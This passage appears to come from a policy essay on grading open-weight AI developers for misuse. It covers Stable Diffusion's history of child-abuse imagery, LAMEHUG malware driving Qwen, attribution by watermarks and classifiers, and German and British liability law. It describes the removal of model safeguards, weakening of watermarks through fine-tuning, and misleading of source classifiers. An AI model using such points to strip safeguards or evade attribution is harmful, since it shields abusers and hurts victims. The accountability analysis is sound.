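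However, the forecasters had many chances to learn from their results, because they answered up to 137 questions and each had a clear answer within months. An open-weight developer may release a few models a year and learn how they are misused late or never. The experiment is good evidence that outcome scores help people who get quick and reliable feedback, but developers of open-weight models seldom get such feedback.

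The wider evidence is mixed. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) pooled nine experiments and found no significant overall difference between outcome and process accountability. Outcome accountability did better on complex tasks and process accountability on simple ones. Preparing a model release is surely a complex task, which would favour outcome accountability, but the results varied greatly within both the complex-task and simple-task groups. The paper's table gives identical sample sizes for two studies, which looks like an error.

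Individual studies also disagree about complex work. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found that process accountability had an advantage on simple tasks but not on complex ones. *How to improve project funding decisions* (van Rinsum, 2020) reports that a focus on process led to better decisions about which projects to fund. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen) found that having to justify the process made no difference to accuracy. These findings do not settle whether an AI rater should measure process or outcomes.

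A rater's preference for process or outcomes may also depend more on trust than on evidence. *Accountability and Ideology*, by Tetlock, Vieider and colleagues, found that managers tended to want outcome accountability for people they distrusted, according to Patil and colleagues. American liberals favoured it for companies' hiring of minorities, and conservatives favoured it for teachers. On learning that people held accountable for outcomes had cheated, participants who already distrusted them wanted stricter outcome targets, while those who trusted them blamed the system. Raters who distrust AI companies will likewise be drawn to counting harm, but companies can manipulate counts as well as paperwork.

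### Forecasting and informing the public

A forecaster can use any information that helps, whether or not it reflects on the developer's character. The record of earlier models is useful because the next release is often a similar decision by the same company. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from a deck of unknown composition, where a player learns something about the rest of the deck from each card. The comparison holds only while the deck stays the same, so a company's record becomes a poorer guide if the company starts filtering its data or stops publishing weights. Only process measures can reveal such a change before the new model is released.

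A rating meant to inform the public about harm has to include outcomes. A woman whose classmates used a model to make sexual images of her has little reason to care how thorough the developer's technical report was. The developer could reply that she wants an accurate public record and an end to the abuse, and that neither requires giving a careful company a low grade. This is a fair objection to grading developers on outcomes, but it does not justify leaving the harm out of the published rating.

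Publishing outcomes may encourage more improvement than only collecting them, a rationale that Mason and Street (2004) describe in their review of hospital reporting. But readers will probably treat a count of abuse as a verdict on the developer. Baron and Hershey concluded that people confuse decisions with their consequences even when they understand the difference, so a warning label may not help much. A rater can at least publish the count separately from the grade, next to an estimate of how many people use the model.

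### When misuse is foreseeable

The argument from luck becomes weaker once a kind of misuse is well known. Baron and Hershey distinguish what only the decision-maker knows, what only the judge knows and what both know. When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, the general danger was already known, since OpenAI had put filters on DALL-E 2. But only a later judge could know how much abuse would follow. By 2025, anyone releasing a similar model could know that too. A rater who marks down the later release for ignoring this abuse is not showing outcome bias, because the information was available to the developer.

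Shavell's model leads to the same conclusion. The appropriate amount of care rises with expected harm, so precautions that were adequate for a first release may be inadequate for a second. This also applies to newcomers, because they can learn from the abuse of competitors' models.

Even on this argument, not every bad outcome is a fault. Suppose two developers both ignore the known danger, and abusers adopt only one of their models. The developers were equally careless, just as Nagel's driver was equally careless whether or not the child appeared. The record of a developer's first release is evidence of how careful it was with the second, but what happens after the second release cannot change how careful it was. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 1997) discusses a similar idea in the economics of law called prospective causation, which concerns how an act affects the risk of harm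 as seen beforehand.

Raters also have to be careful about what they call foreseeable. Fischhoff found in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* that people who knew how an event had turned out thought that result had been more likely, and were largely unaware that the knowledge had affected them. A rater can guard against this by relying on court cases, hotline reports and studies that were public before the release. The test should cover what the developer could easily have found out as well as what it knew, so that a company can't avoid blame by not looking.

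Knowing about a danger also doesn't make a developer negligent unless it could have taken a reasonable precaution. If filtering the training data would have prevented much of the abuse at modest cost, the developer was at fault for not filtering it. If determined users could have defeated any precaution by modifying the model, the developer's only choice was whether to release the weights, and the rater has to weigh the expected abuse against the benefits of an open model. People can disagree about how to weigh these even when they agree on every fact about the misuse.

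### One release or a developer's whole record

A process grade for a single release should depend on what the developer knew and did at the time. It should change later only if someone discovers more about the preparation, for instance that the filtering the developer described never took place. Lowering the grade every year as new victims come forward would make it a measure of harm. It would also give the developer little to act on, because nobody can recall released weights.

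A grade for the developer over time can also include how the company responded to earlier harm. Suppose a company takes reasonable precautions with its first model, and people still abuse it widely. If the company releases a second model with the same precautions, its grade should fall, even if nobody has yet abused the new one. If it improves its filtering and testing, its grade should rise, even if the total number of victims is still growing, because the grade measures the company's conduct rather than total harm.

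A longer record also reduces the effect of luck somewhat, since four badly abused models in a row are harder to explain as accidents than one. But popularity tends to carry over from one model to the next, so a careful developer with a large following could have four bad outcomes just because many people use its models. A rater should compare the record with those of similarly popular models before treating it as evidence of carelessness.

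All of this requires a record of misuse with reliable dates. A court judgment in 2026 may establish that someone misused a model in 2023, but it cannot show that the developer knew about such misuse when it released the model's successor in 2024.

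## Collecting and grading the record of misuse

Stable Diffusion probably has the fullest record of misuse of any open-weight image model, but the main facts took sixteen months to come out. The order in which they emerged shows what each developer could have known when it released a model.

### Stable Diffusion from release to withdrawal

ActuIA, an AI news site, reported that a copy of Stable Diffusion had leaked before its official release and that users of an internet forum had made nude images with it. Stability AI published the weights in August 2022 under CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), a licence that had to accompany every copy and made users responsible for using the model ethically and legally. The company wrote in its announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, that the settings of the model's content filter "can be readily adjusted", so it knew from the first day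 that the filter would restrain only users who were willing to keep it.

Version 1.5 came out that October, and at least five organisations contributed to it. *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), a case study by the child-safety non-profit Thorn, describes their roles. Runway, a New York company, released the model, building on earlier work with CompVis, a research group at a Munich university. Stability AI supplied the computing power. The training images came from LAION-5B, an index of billions of online pictures and captions. The non-profit LAION curated the index, and Stability AI and Hugging Face funded it.

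Derivatives followed almost immediately. *Deepfakes on Demand* dates the first one on CivitAI that imitated a real person to November 2022, and by December 2024 people were uploading almost 2,400 a month.

In June 2023, Thorn and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group, published *Generative ML and CSAM*, a report on offenders' use of open-source image generators. Thorn says the two organizations found offenders making CSAM with version 1.5 during this research. At the time, realistic AI images made up less than 1% of the abuse files in the offender communities Thorn had sampled. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse imagery online and works to have it removed, also raised the alarm that year. It identified more than 20,000 suspected AI-generated images (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025, *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*).

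In December, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported suspected child abuse images in the training dataset LAION-5B. Thiel searched for known abuse images by comparing hashes, digital fingerprints that let a computer recognise a picture without anyone having to look at it. He used classifiers and searches for similar images to find further candidates. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view any abuse material themselves, and a Canadian child-protection centre confirmed the matches where it could. The researchers found more than 3,200 suspected images, and outside experts validated about a third of them, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024).

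This finding belongs on the process side of a rating, because it concerns how the developers prepared the model. It is strong evidence that nobody had cleaned the index properly, but much weaker evidence that the images caused later abuse. The 3,200 images were scattered among some 5.8 billion entries in the index, and Stable Diffusion's developers trained on only parts of it. The Stanford researchers thought the images had probably made harmful output easier to produce, but finding them in the data doesn't measure that effect.

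In 2022, a careful developer could have learned that LAION data contained pornography. LAION itself warned that harmful content might remain in the index. *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) reports that Google built an image generator, Imagen, on a LAION dataset and decided in 2022 not to release it after an audit found pornography and racist slurs in the data. Finding the child abuse images took a deliberate search, but Thiel ran that search largely with existing tools.

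LAION took its datasets offline when the Stanford report appeared. Thiel also wanted legitimate platforms to stop offering version 1.5, which his report called "the most popular model for generating explicit imagery". Runway removed the model from Hugging Face eight months later, in late August 2024, the same week that LAION put a cleaned index online. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. But David Evan Harris, who was writing an essay about the model's misuse, had just contacted several of the organisations involved, and when he announced the removal, he attributed it to that outreach. The timing favours his account, though Runway has not confirmed it.

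The withdrawal had little visible effect on supply. Thorn found that GitHub and CivitAI still offered the model, and *Deepfakes on Demand*, published in 2025, reported over 3 million monthly downloads of version 1.5 from Hugging Face itself. In November 2024, Thorn still described it as the most popular base model among offenders.

### What Stability AI has said and changed

Stability AI responded to the Stanford report by saying that it had not released the version at issue and hosted only filtered versions of Stable Diffusion. It said it had taken "proactive steps" against misuse since becoming the sole developer. The first claim is correct for version 1.5, which Runway released. But Stability AI had paid for the computing and helped to fund the index, and it had released version 1.4 two months earlier. A rater should record all of these facts, however it later divides responsibility between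 the companies.

The company did change its practices. It removed nude images from the training data for version 2, and in 2024 it and nine other companies signed child-safety principles that Thorn had helped to draw up. On its current safety page, *Stable Safety*, Stability AI says it filters unsafe images out of the training data "in versions of Stable Diffusion developed exclusively by Stability AI", which leaves out version 1.5. It also says it screens requests and outputs on its hosted services and uses the Internet Watch Foundation's list of hashes.

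All of this is useful process evidence, but it comes from the company. Stability AI calls the filters "robust" on the page but gives no figures for what they catch. A rater could ask the company for those figures, and should note the date of each change to avoid crediting an early model with a later precaution.

### Court records

Prosecutors, unlike most researchers, can search a suspect's computer. In May 2024 federal prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Steven Anderegg, then 42, with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors and sending some to a 15-year-old boy. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors*, he had made thousands of realistic images with Stable Diffusion. The department cited evidence from his devices and said he had messaged the boy that he used the model.

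This is unusually good evidence for a rater because the files on the devices and the suspect's own account both point to the same tool, but it has gaps. The charges are allegations, which an indictment does not prove. AEI's *Generative AI and Child Sexual Abuse Material* quotes the government's brief as referring to "Stable Diffusion (produced by Stability AI)", which doesn't identify a version. If Anderegg used version 1.5, Runway rather than Stability AI released his model. GZERO Media (2024) reported that he had also used add-ons, so the images may have come from a derivative model.

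A prosecutor does not need to fill any of these gaps, because he or she has to prove what the defendant did and can leave out the model's version number. A rater who wants the version number may have to look for it in forensic exhibits or testimony, and many cases will have neither.

Court records also cover only people the police find out about. Instagram reported Anderegg's account for distributing images, but someone who makes similar images and never shares them will probably not be caught. Prosecution counts also depend on each country's laws, so they will vary between countries even if the amount of abuse does not. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026), a US district court has ruled that the constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated CSAM, though not its production.

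### Hotline assessments

The Internet Watch Foundation's analysts have legal permission to view abuse imagery, so they can confirm that an item is criminal, while most researchers aren't allowed to look at it. In 2025 they assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. The analysts also grade severity, which few other sources do. They put 65% of the AI videos in the most extreme category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos they saw.

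The trend depends heavily on what the foundation counts. Its press release *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) reports that the 8,029 items were only 14% more than in 2024. Yet reports of such imagery rose by 154% in a year, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%*. The foundation's *IWF urges for ‘loophole’ to be closed in proposed EU laws* (2025) reports a 400% rise in webpages, from 42 in the first half of 2024 to 210 in the first half of 2025. These figures can all be right, because a single webpage can hold one image or hundreds.

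In the first half of 2026 the foundation identified 6,310 images, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. That works out at nearly three times the monthly rate. The right comparison is with 4,512 and not with 8,029, which includes videos. (The 4,512 images and 3,443 videos add up to 74 fewer than 8,029, and the foundation's published totals do not explain the difference.)

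If the 2025 total of 8,029 was a 14% rise, the 2024 total was about 7,000, and nearly all of those items were still images. The number of stills would then have fallen by about a third in 2025 before rising sharply in 2026. It may really have fallen, or the analysts may have spent more of their time on videos, so neither year's change is a reliable measure of how much abuse people committed.

The foundation does not say which models made the items in its hotline figures, and a rating of developers would need that information. The leap in videos came while people were adopting open-weight video generators, but the figures don't show whether any of those generators was responsible. Files sometimes carry information about the software that made them, but it is often gone by the time an analyst sees them.

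The foundation says that open-source systems remain the "tool of choice" for offenders. Its analysts have seen offenders warn one another against hosted services, including xAI's Grok Imagine, because the provider might trace them, and some forums ban people who use such services. This is good evidence of what those communities prefer, but a rater cannot use it to determine whether a given image came from Stable Diffusion, Flux or something else. The foundation also stresses that its analysts see only part of what exists.

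### Counts of derivatives

Derivatives on public platforms can usually be linked to a base model because the uploader names it. For part of *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute searched Hugging Face and CivitAI for derivatives of two model families, Stable Diffusion and Black Forest Labs' Flux. They excluded those with few downloads and labelled the other 15,349 by hand, using names and descriptions to judge whether each was meant to imitate a real person.

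| Model family | Derivatives examined | Imitating real people | Downloads of these on CivitAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 10,991 | 810 (7.3%) | 759,049 |
| Flux | 4,358 | 1,271 (29%) | 721,705 |

Flux came out in August 2024, about four months before the data end, yet its derivatives that imitated real people had already been downloaded nearly as often as Stable Diffusion's. Across both families, 96% of the derivatives that imitated real people imitated women. Raters can use counts like this to compare developers, and the percentages account for differences in how many people modify each model.

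But these figures count tools, not the images made with them. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, and download figures don't show how many pictures, if any, each person made. Not every picture of a real person is sexual, either. Only 127 of the 810 Stable Diffusion derivatives had names that pointed to sexual content, though the researchers suspect that uploaders disguise the purpose to get round the platforms' rules. In the study's wider count of CivitAI derivatives, one user had uploaded 975, so a few prolific users can shift the total.

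A rater who counts only models on the large platforms will also miss almost all of the worst material. Hawkins and colleagues found no derivatives on CivitAI designed for realistic depictions of minors, and the platform said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM. In December 2025, Internet Watch Foundation analysts found 202 models on a single dark-web forum, some built to reproduce the likenesses of known victims.

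### Journalism and incident databases

Raters can often learn from news stories what a developer had been told, and when, because reporters are good at getting companies to make dated statements on the record. The Associated Press, for example, published both Stability AI's statement of December 2023 and Runway's explanation of its withdrawal.

Reporters seldom identify a model themselves, however, so a long list of articles can rest on very few investigations. For example, the claim that offenders favoured version 1.5 appears in the joint report by Thorn and Stanford, Thiel's later report, Thorn's case study, and Harris and Willner's essay for IEEE Spectrum, *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Thorn advised Harris and Willner for months and gave them an advance copy of its case study. Thorn also says that one outside firm, CameraForensics, found a similar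 pattern. A search would turn up dozens of articles repeating the claim, but a rater has perhaps two or three independent sources for it.

Incident databases collect such articles and sort them into cases. The AI Incident Database, which anyone can search or add to, files the Anderegg prosecution as one incident with four reports attached, including The Washington Post's *In novel case, U.S. charges man with making child sex abuse images* (2024). It also files the abuse images in LAION's index as one incident, with 18 reports. The two count equally in the total, although the first concerns one man's alleged crimes and the second concerns data behind a whole family of models. Counting the attached reports instead would mostly measure press attention.

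The database is still the quickest way to find cases that a rater would otherwise miss. The rater then has to trace each case back to whoever examined the evidence.

### A language model inside malware

Investigators can sometimes identify the exact open-weight model used in an attack, as a case from Ukraine shows. On 10 July 2025 CERT-UA, the government's computer emergency team, learned that government bodies were receiving emails that appeared to come from a ministry official. The attachment contained a program, which CERT-UA named LAMEHUG, that collected information about the infected computer and copied documents from it. CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025) reports that the program sent written descriptions of these tasks to a language model, which turned them into commands for the computer to run. *LAMEHUG* (2026), an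 entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking methods, calls it the first known malware to work this way.

CERT-UA identified the model as Qwen 2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, one of Alibaba's open-weight models, and said the program accessed it through Hugging Face's online service. The analysts could examine the program, and software that calls a model through such a service normally has to name the model. They therefore did not have to guess from the style of the output, as someone with only a finished image would.

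CERT-UA was less sure who was behind the attack, which it linked with "moderate" confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Russian special services control. A rater should apply that confidence level only to the attackers' identity and record the judgement about the model separately.

The identification was easy partly because the attackers used a copy of the model on someone else's servers, so the open-weight model was working like a hosted one here. If they had downloaded Qwen and run it on their own machines, the program might have contained only a server's address. The AI Incident Database lists both Hugging Face and Alibaba as alleged developers, though Hugging Face only provided access to the model.

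### A scale of evidence

These sources differ too much for a rater to add them together. The rater can instead grade each one on a five-level scale for how firmly it links a particular model to actual harm.

| Level | What the evidence establishes | Case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A court finding or published forensic analysis names the exact model used in a particular case | Qwen 2.5-Coder in LAMEHUG |
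| 2 | Investigators with access to the evidence name the model, but the claim is untested or the version is missing | Stable Diffusion in the Anderegg charges |
| 3 | Specialists who studied offenders' activity name the model as widely used, without linking it to particular items | Stable Diffusion 1.5, according to Thorn and Stanford |
| 4 | A derivative of a named model appears to be built for abuse, but nobody has recorded what people made with it | Sexualised derivatives of real people in *Deepfakes on Demand* |
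| 5 | Experts confirm the abuse, and a model of this type was probably used | The Internet Watch Foundation's 8,029 items |

Level 4 evidence is weak because the rater knows the model but has to infer the harm, and level 5 evidence is weak because the model is unknown, even though the harm is certain. It would be a mistake to combine the two by assuming that the most popular base model for derivatives also made most of the images that hotlines find. I ranked derivatives higher only because a rating is about particular developers, and a rater can't count the foundation's total against any one of them.

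A level measures how sure the rater can be, not how much harm occurred. LAMEHUG, a single campaign, is at the top, while thousands of confirmed abuse items are at the bottom. A rater who kept only the top two levels would have a very reliable record that left out most of the known abuse. Level 3 evidence is probably the most useful for image models because it names a model and describes a pattern of use, but the rater has to check how many separate investigations support it.

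Some evidence does not belong on the scale. The abuse images in LAION-5B show a failure of preparation, so they count under process. Kamachee and colleagues' figures for explicit videos made with Wan include lawful material, so a rater could not place them until someone separated out the abuse. In the first half of 2026, children in Britain made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed someone had faked, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). The harm to those children may be severe, but some of the images may have come from ordinary editing software, so the reports do not yet establish that any AI model was involved.

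Each entry should give the date of the misuse, the date it became public, the exact model version if known, and the original investigator. Entries can then move between levels as evidence arrives. A conviction would settle whether Anderegg committed the crimes, but his case would reach level 1 only if the court record also showed which version of Stable Diffusion he used.

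## Deciding whose model was used and who answers for it

Because the version number is missing in the Anderegg case, at least two companies may have released the model he allegedly used. Researchers have developed several ways to work out which model made an image, or which older model a derivative came from. Even when the model has been firmly identified, a rater still has to decide how much of the harm the developer should answer for.

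### Labels and watermarks

The easiest evidence to use is the text that image software writes into the file. Internet Watch Foundation analysts sometimes find that an AI-generated image still contains the names of the model, software and add-ons used to make it. From these names, a rater would know whose model the offender used and whether it was a derivative. But people can often remove all of this metadata, so the images that still have it probably come disproportionately from careless offenders, who may not use the same models as careful ones.

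Some companies have begun to attach more formal labels. C2PA, an industry coalition co-founded by Adobe, sets standards for recording a file's origin. *AI Watermarking* (2026) lists Meta and OpenAI among the companies that plan to add such records to their images. In the EU, labelling duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). These labels help viewers recognise AI images, but a rater also needs the name of the model. If a company adds the label on its own servers, images that people make by running the model on their own computers won't have it.

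A watermark is a signal hidden in the picture, so it can remain when the metadata is lost. The developer of an open-weight model has to train the model to produce the signal, and further training can weaken it. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning two watermarked image generators on 50 unmarked pictures. Afterwards, a detector read 70% of the watermark's bits correctly from one generator and 65% from the other, compared with about 50% for guessing. A watermark in the decoder, the part that produces the finished picture, did not weaken because this kind of fine-tuning doesn't change the decoder, but anyone running the model can change the decoder too.

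*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) warns that people may also destroy a text model's watermark, even unintentionally, by merging, which combines the weights of several models into one. It proposes a form of training to prevent this. *IncreFA* (2026) points out that watermarks also depend on developers' cooperation.

### Traces in the picture

Generators also leave unintended traces in their images. Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026), in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, trained a small neural network to recognise them. The network splits an image into squares 64 pixels wide, predicts the source of each square from its fine texture, and combines the predictions. It identified the right model for 98.9% of test images from 25 generators that had all received the same captions, and for 95.0% of a more realistic collection from 27 generators.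 A version trained on damaged images also performed well on compressed, resized and cropped images.

Those error rates apply only when the true source is on the network's list of candidates. When Livne and colleagues added images from generators that were not in its training data, the network usually identified them as unfamiliar. It did worst on images from derivatives of known models, which it attributed to a related model with high confidence. A rater who only needs to know the model family could accept that mistake, but it would be unfair to the related model's author.

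Shared components can also mislead a classifier. The network grouped the image generator HiDream with Black Forest Labs' Flux models because HiDream reuses the Flux autoencoder, which converts pictures to and from a compressed form. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it takes another model's weights, not if it merely shares the same architecture or code. HiDream borrowed one component, so it fits neither case neatly. A rater should not count abuse committed with HiDream against Black Forest Labs just because a classifier groups their models together.

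Telling derivatives of the same model apart is harder. *Intra-Architecture Source Attribution for Stable Diffusion* (Dayal, Garg and Sen, 2026) tested a classifier on Stable Diffusion XL and nine of its derivatives. The classifier was right 99.03% of the time when the prompts resembled those in its training data and 88.55% of the time when they did not. For one derivative, accuracy on the unfamiliar prompts fell to 70.5%. The lower figures are the better guide for abusive images, because a lawfully trained classifier would have had none in its training data.

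All ten models in that test were public, so the researchers could generate thousands of images with each. Investigators may have only a few images from a derivative that offenders share privately. With ten reference images per source, the method in *Attribution as Retrieval* (2026) identified the correct source 62.3% of the time, and Livne and colleagues reached about 72% in a similar test.

Even a small error rate can substantially inflate the count for a developer whose model made few of the images. Suppose a hotline uses a classifier that identifies the source model correctly 95% of the time on 1,000 abusive images, 20 of which came from one developer's model. The classifier will correctly attribute about 19 of those 20. It will also misattribute about 49 of the other 980. If a fifth of those errors name the same developer, about 10 of the 29 images attributed to it will have come from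 other developers' models.

Someone could also try to fool the classifier. Livne and colleagues did not test deliberate evasion, but when they transferred one generator's fine texture onto real photographs, the classifier increasingly attributed the photographs to that generator. A match is therefore a good reason to look for other evidence, such as files on a suspect's computer, but it is a poor substitute for that evidence.

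### Tests of services and weights

Investigators sometimes have access to a website that makes abusive images but not to the model behind it. Its operator may claim to be running an ordinary open-weight model, which would put the blame on the original developer. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (Cheung, Dantam and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to check this claim. An auditor requests a batch of images from the service and another from the original model, then compares a statistical property of the two batches, which is roughly the number of independent ways to vary each picture while keeping it realistic.

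Cheung and colleagues scored the test by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test scored 1.000 at telling the original model from its adaptations, but 0.855 at telling this family from unrelated models, so it is better at showing that someone altered a model than at showing whose model it was. The experiments covered only five adaptations and five unrelated models, and they assumed that the operator had made no special effort to evade the test.

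When investigators have the derivative itself, they can compare its weights with those of known models. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, built a tool that does this for language models by sampling the weights at matching positions. It named the correct parent in all 13 cases where a parent was among the eight candidates, and it made no false matches across 107 unrelated pairs. The tool can also take some merges apart, because the weights of a merged model are close to a weighted average of its parents' weights:

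y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ, where α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ = 1

Here y is the sample from the merged model, each x is the matching sample from one parent, and each α is that parent's share. For one merge with a published recipe, the tool's estimates came within 0.011 of the true shares.

Later changes to a model weaken this evidence. Bin Adil and Aamir score how much better a mixture of parent models explains the weights than any single parent does. An exact merge scores nearly 1, but a merge with further training scores about 0.4, and a model that is not a merge can score 0.25 by chance. The tool also cannot detect distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's outputs without copying any weights.

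Knowing a model's parent models may not be enough to assign responsibility either. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that a merged language model still recognisably resembled all three of its sources, but a rater can't tell from that resemblance which source supplied a harmful ability. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) note that many tests show only that two models are related, not which came first. They propose a test meant to show the order and have tried it on language models and image-generating models.

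Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake a tool for tracing a model's origin can make, and *AttnDiff* (2026) warns that wrong attributions could lead to legal accusations against legitimate open-source developers. In 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain weights in Huawei's Pangu model and Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei denied having derived its model from Qwen, and people argued about the number for days before someone compared it with the scores of unrelated pairs, which range from about 0.3 to 0.7. A rater who publishes a match should also publish how its score compares with those of unrelated pairs.

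### What uploaders declare

For most derivatives, a rater can identify the parent model only from what the uploader declares. Hugging Face lets uploaders name a parent model but doesn't require them to or check what they enter. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these declarations to draw family trees from data on 1.86 million models. One IBM language model had 146 recorded descendants across five generations, and one of the Flux models had more recorded direct descendants than any other model on the site.

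Laufer and colleagues also found that child models tend to have shorter documentation than their parents and more permissive licences, sometimes contrary to the parent's terms. A later derivative's page may therefore omit a ban on abuse that the developer wrote into the original licence.

Hugging Face had 2.9 million repositories by July 2026. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a measurement in which more than 60% of its models declared no parent model. Uploaders with something to hide have the most reason not to declare one. Counts based on declared parents will therefore miss many derivatives, and may miss a larger share of the abusive ones.

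### Whether the developer shares the blame

Kamachee and colleagues hold that developers of video models "foreseeably contribute to mitigatable downstream harm" when they train a realistic generator without effectively filtering out sexual material, add too few safeguards afterwards, and then release the weights. They also blame platforms that do not look for and remove models designed for abuse. They do not oppose openness as such, and one co-author, Stella Biderman, works at EleutherAI, a non-profit that releases open models.

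The history of Stable Diffusion shows how much others contributed to its abuse. Stability AI released the model in August 2022, and early abuse mostly targeted celebrities. It spread to private people after outsiders released software, beginning that September, that made the model much easier to personalise. Stability AI could not have stopped them because the model was already out, but it could have taken their software into account before releasing its next model.

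Others put the responsibility on the people who misuse a model. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a program that removes safeguards from language models, compares AI to a search engine. He told NPR that its use by criminals is "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools", according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. He objects to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable, and fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever. Developers have taken a similar position. Stable Diffusion's licence made users responsible for ethical use, and Mistral says businesses can add whatever controls they need.

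Weidmann's argument bears mainly on whether unrestricted models should exist. Someone could agree with him about that and still expect a developer to remove child abuse images from its training data. His argument also does little to help a rater compare companies. In every recorded case, a user chose to commit the abuse, so that choice can't justify grading one developer above another.

The user's blame also does not reduce the developer's. A court can hold a user fully responsible for making an image while a rater faults the developer for making such images easy to produce. How much the derivative's author contributed is more useful for a rating because it varies from case to case. Some authors change almost nothing, and others add the abusive ability themselves.

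### How German law treats the developer

*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) finds support for both views in German criminal law. Two public prosecutors and two legal scholars separately analysed invented cases, then discussed their differences until they agreed. In the basic case, a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose image model and deliberately makes realistic CSAM with it. The developer used state-of-the-art safeguards during training but has no control over the model after release. The researchers then varied the case, for example by having someone else modify the model or by running it as a hosted service.

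Under German law, the user is the main offender in the basic case. The person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding the crime if they at least knowingly accepted the risk, but not if they were merely careless. That person might be a researcher, an independent programmer or, because companies cannot commit crimes, a company's legal representative.

If an outsider modified the model, liability shifts mainly to whoever modified it last, because the original developer is further removed from the user. But Mojica-Hanke and colleagues say that anyone whose contribution enabled the misuse may still be liable, which could include the original developer.

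A developer is unlikely to be convicted of aiding a crime if its model has state-of-the-art safeguards that reduce the risk to a tolerable level, while missing or outdated safeguards may suggest that it accepted the risk. A downloadable model is judged by the state of the art when the user downloads it, not when the developer released it. A developer that leaves an old model on its page can therefore fall below the standard without doing anything. Raters could adopt the same principle. Nobody can recall the copies already in circulation, but a developer can stop offering new ones, so raters could treat each year that it keeps offering a badly abused model as a new decision and grade it.

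Terms of use that forbid CSAM do not protect the developer, and prosecutors might cite them as evidence that the developer foresaw the danger. A stated purpose that includes nudity could also help prove intent.

No court has tested this analysis. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues know of no pending criminal case against an AI provider, and they accept that other lawyers may disagree with them. They mention a German precedent from 1998, when a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a two-year suspended sentence because customers had used the internet service to reach CSAM. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year.

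The requirement of intent exists because a conviction can send someone to prison. A rater does not need to copy it and can reasonably mark a company down for carelessness.

### The British offences

Liability under British law depends on what someone made the model for. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it is an offence to make or adapt anything, including a program, for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess or supply such a thing. The maximum sentence is five years. Suppliers have a defence if they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what they were supplying. A hosting service commits no offence if it did not know what a user had uploaded and removes it promptly on finding out.

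The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse. This puts criminal responsibility on the author of the derivative model and on people who knowingly pass it on. The Act also lets ministers authorise organisations to possess such models for testing, which could allow an approved body to trace their origins.

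The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to Tang's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), but the official online text still marks the section *Child sexual abuse image-generators* as not yet in force.

A separate offence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, covers generators of fake intimate images. It applies if a reasonable person would think the generator was made or supplied for that use. Defendants have a defence if they prove they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using it without the consent of the person shown, which is close to a process measure. The developer of a general-purpose model would probably never need this defence, while the maker of an app advertised for undressing people would find it very hard to use.

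### Models with their safeguards removed

Some derivatives are hard to place on either side of the British line. A person who removes a model's safeguards may add no abusive material and have no particular crime in mind. Michigan Public reports that in May 2026 Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular technique for doing this, up from about 600 in 2024. The site's growth over that time explains only part of the tenfold rise.

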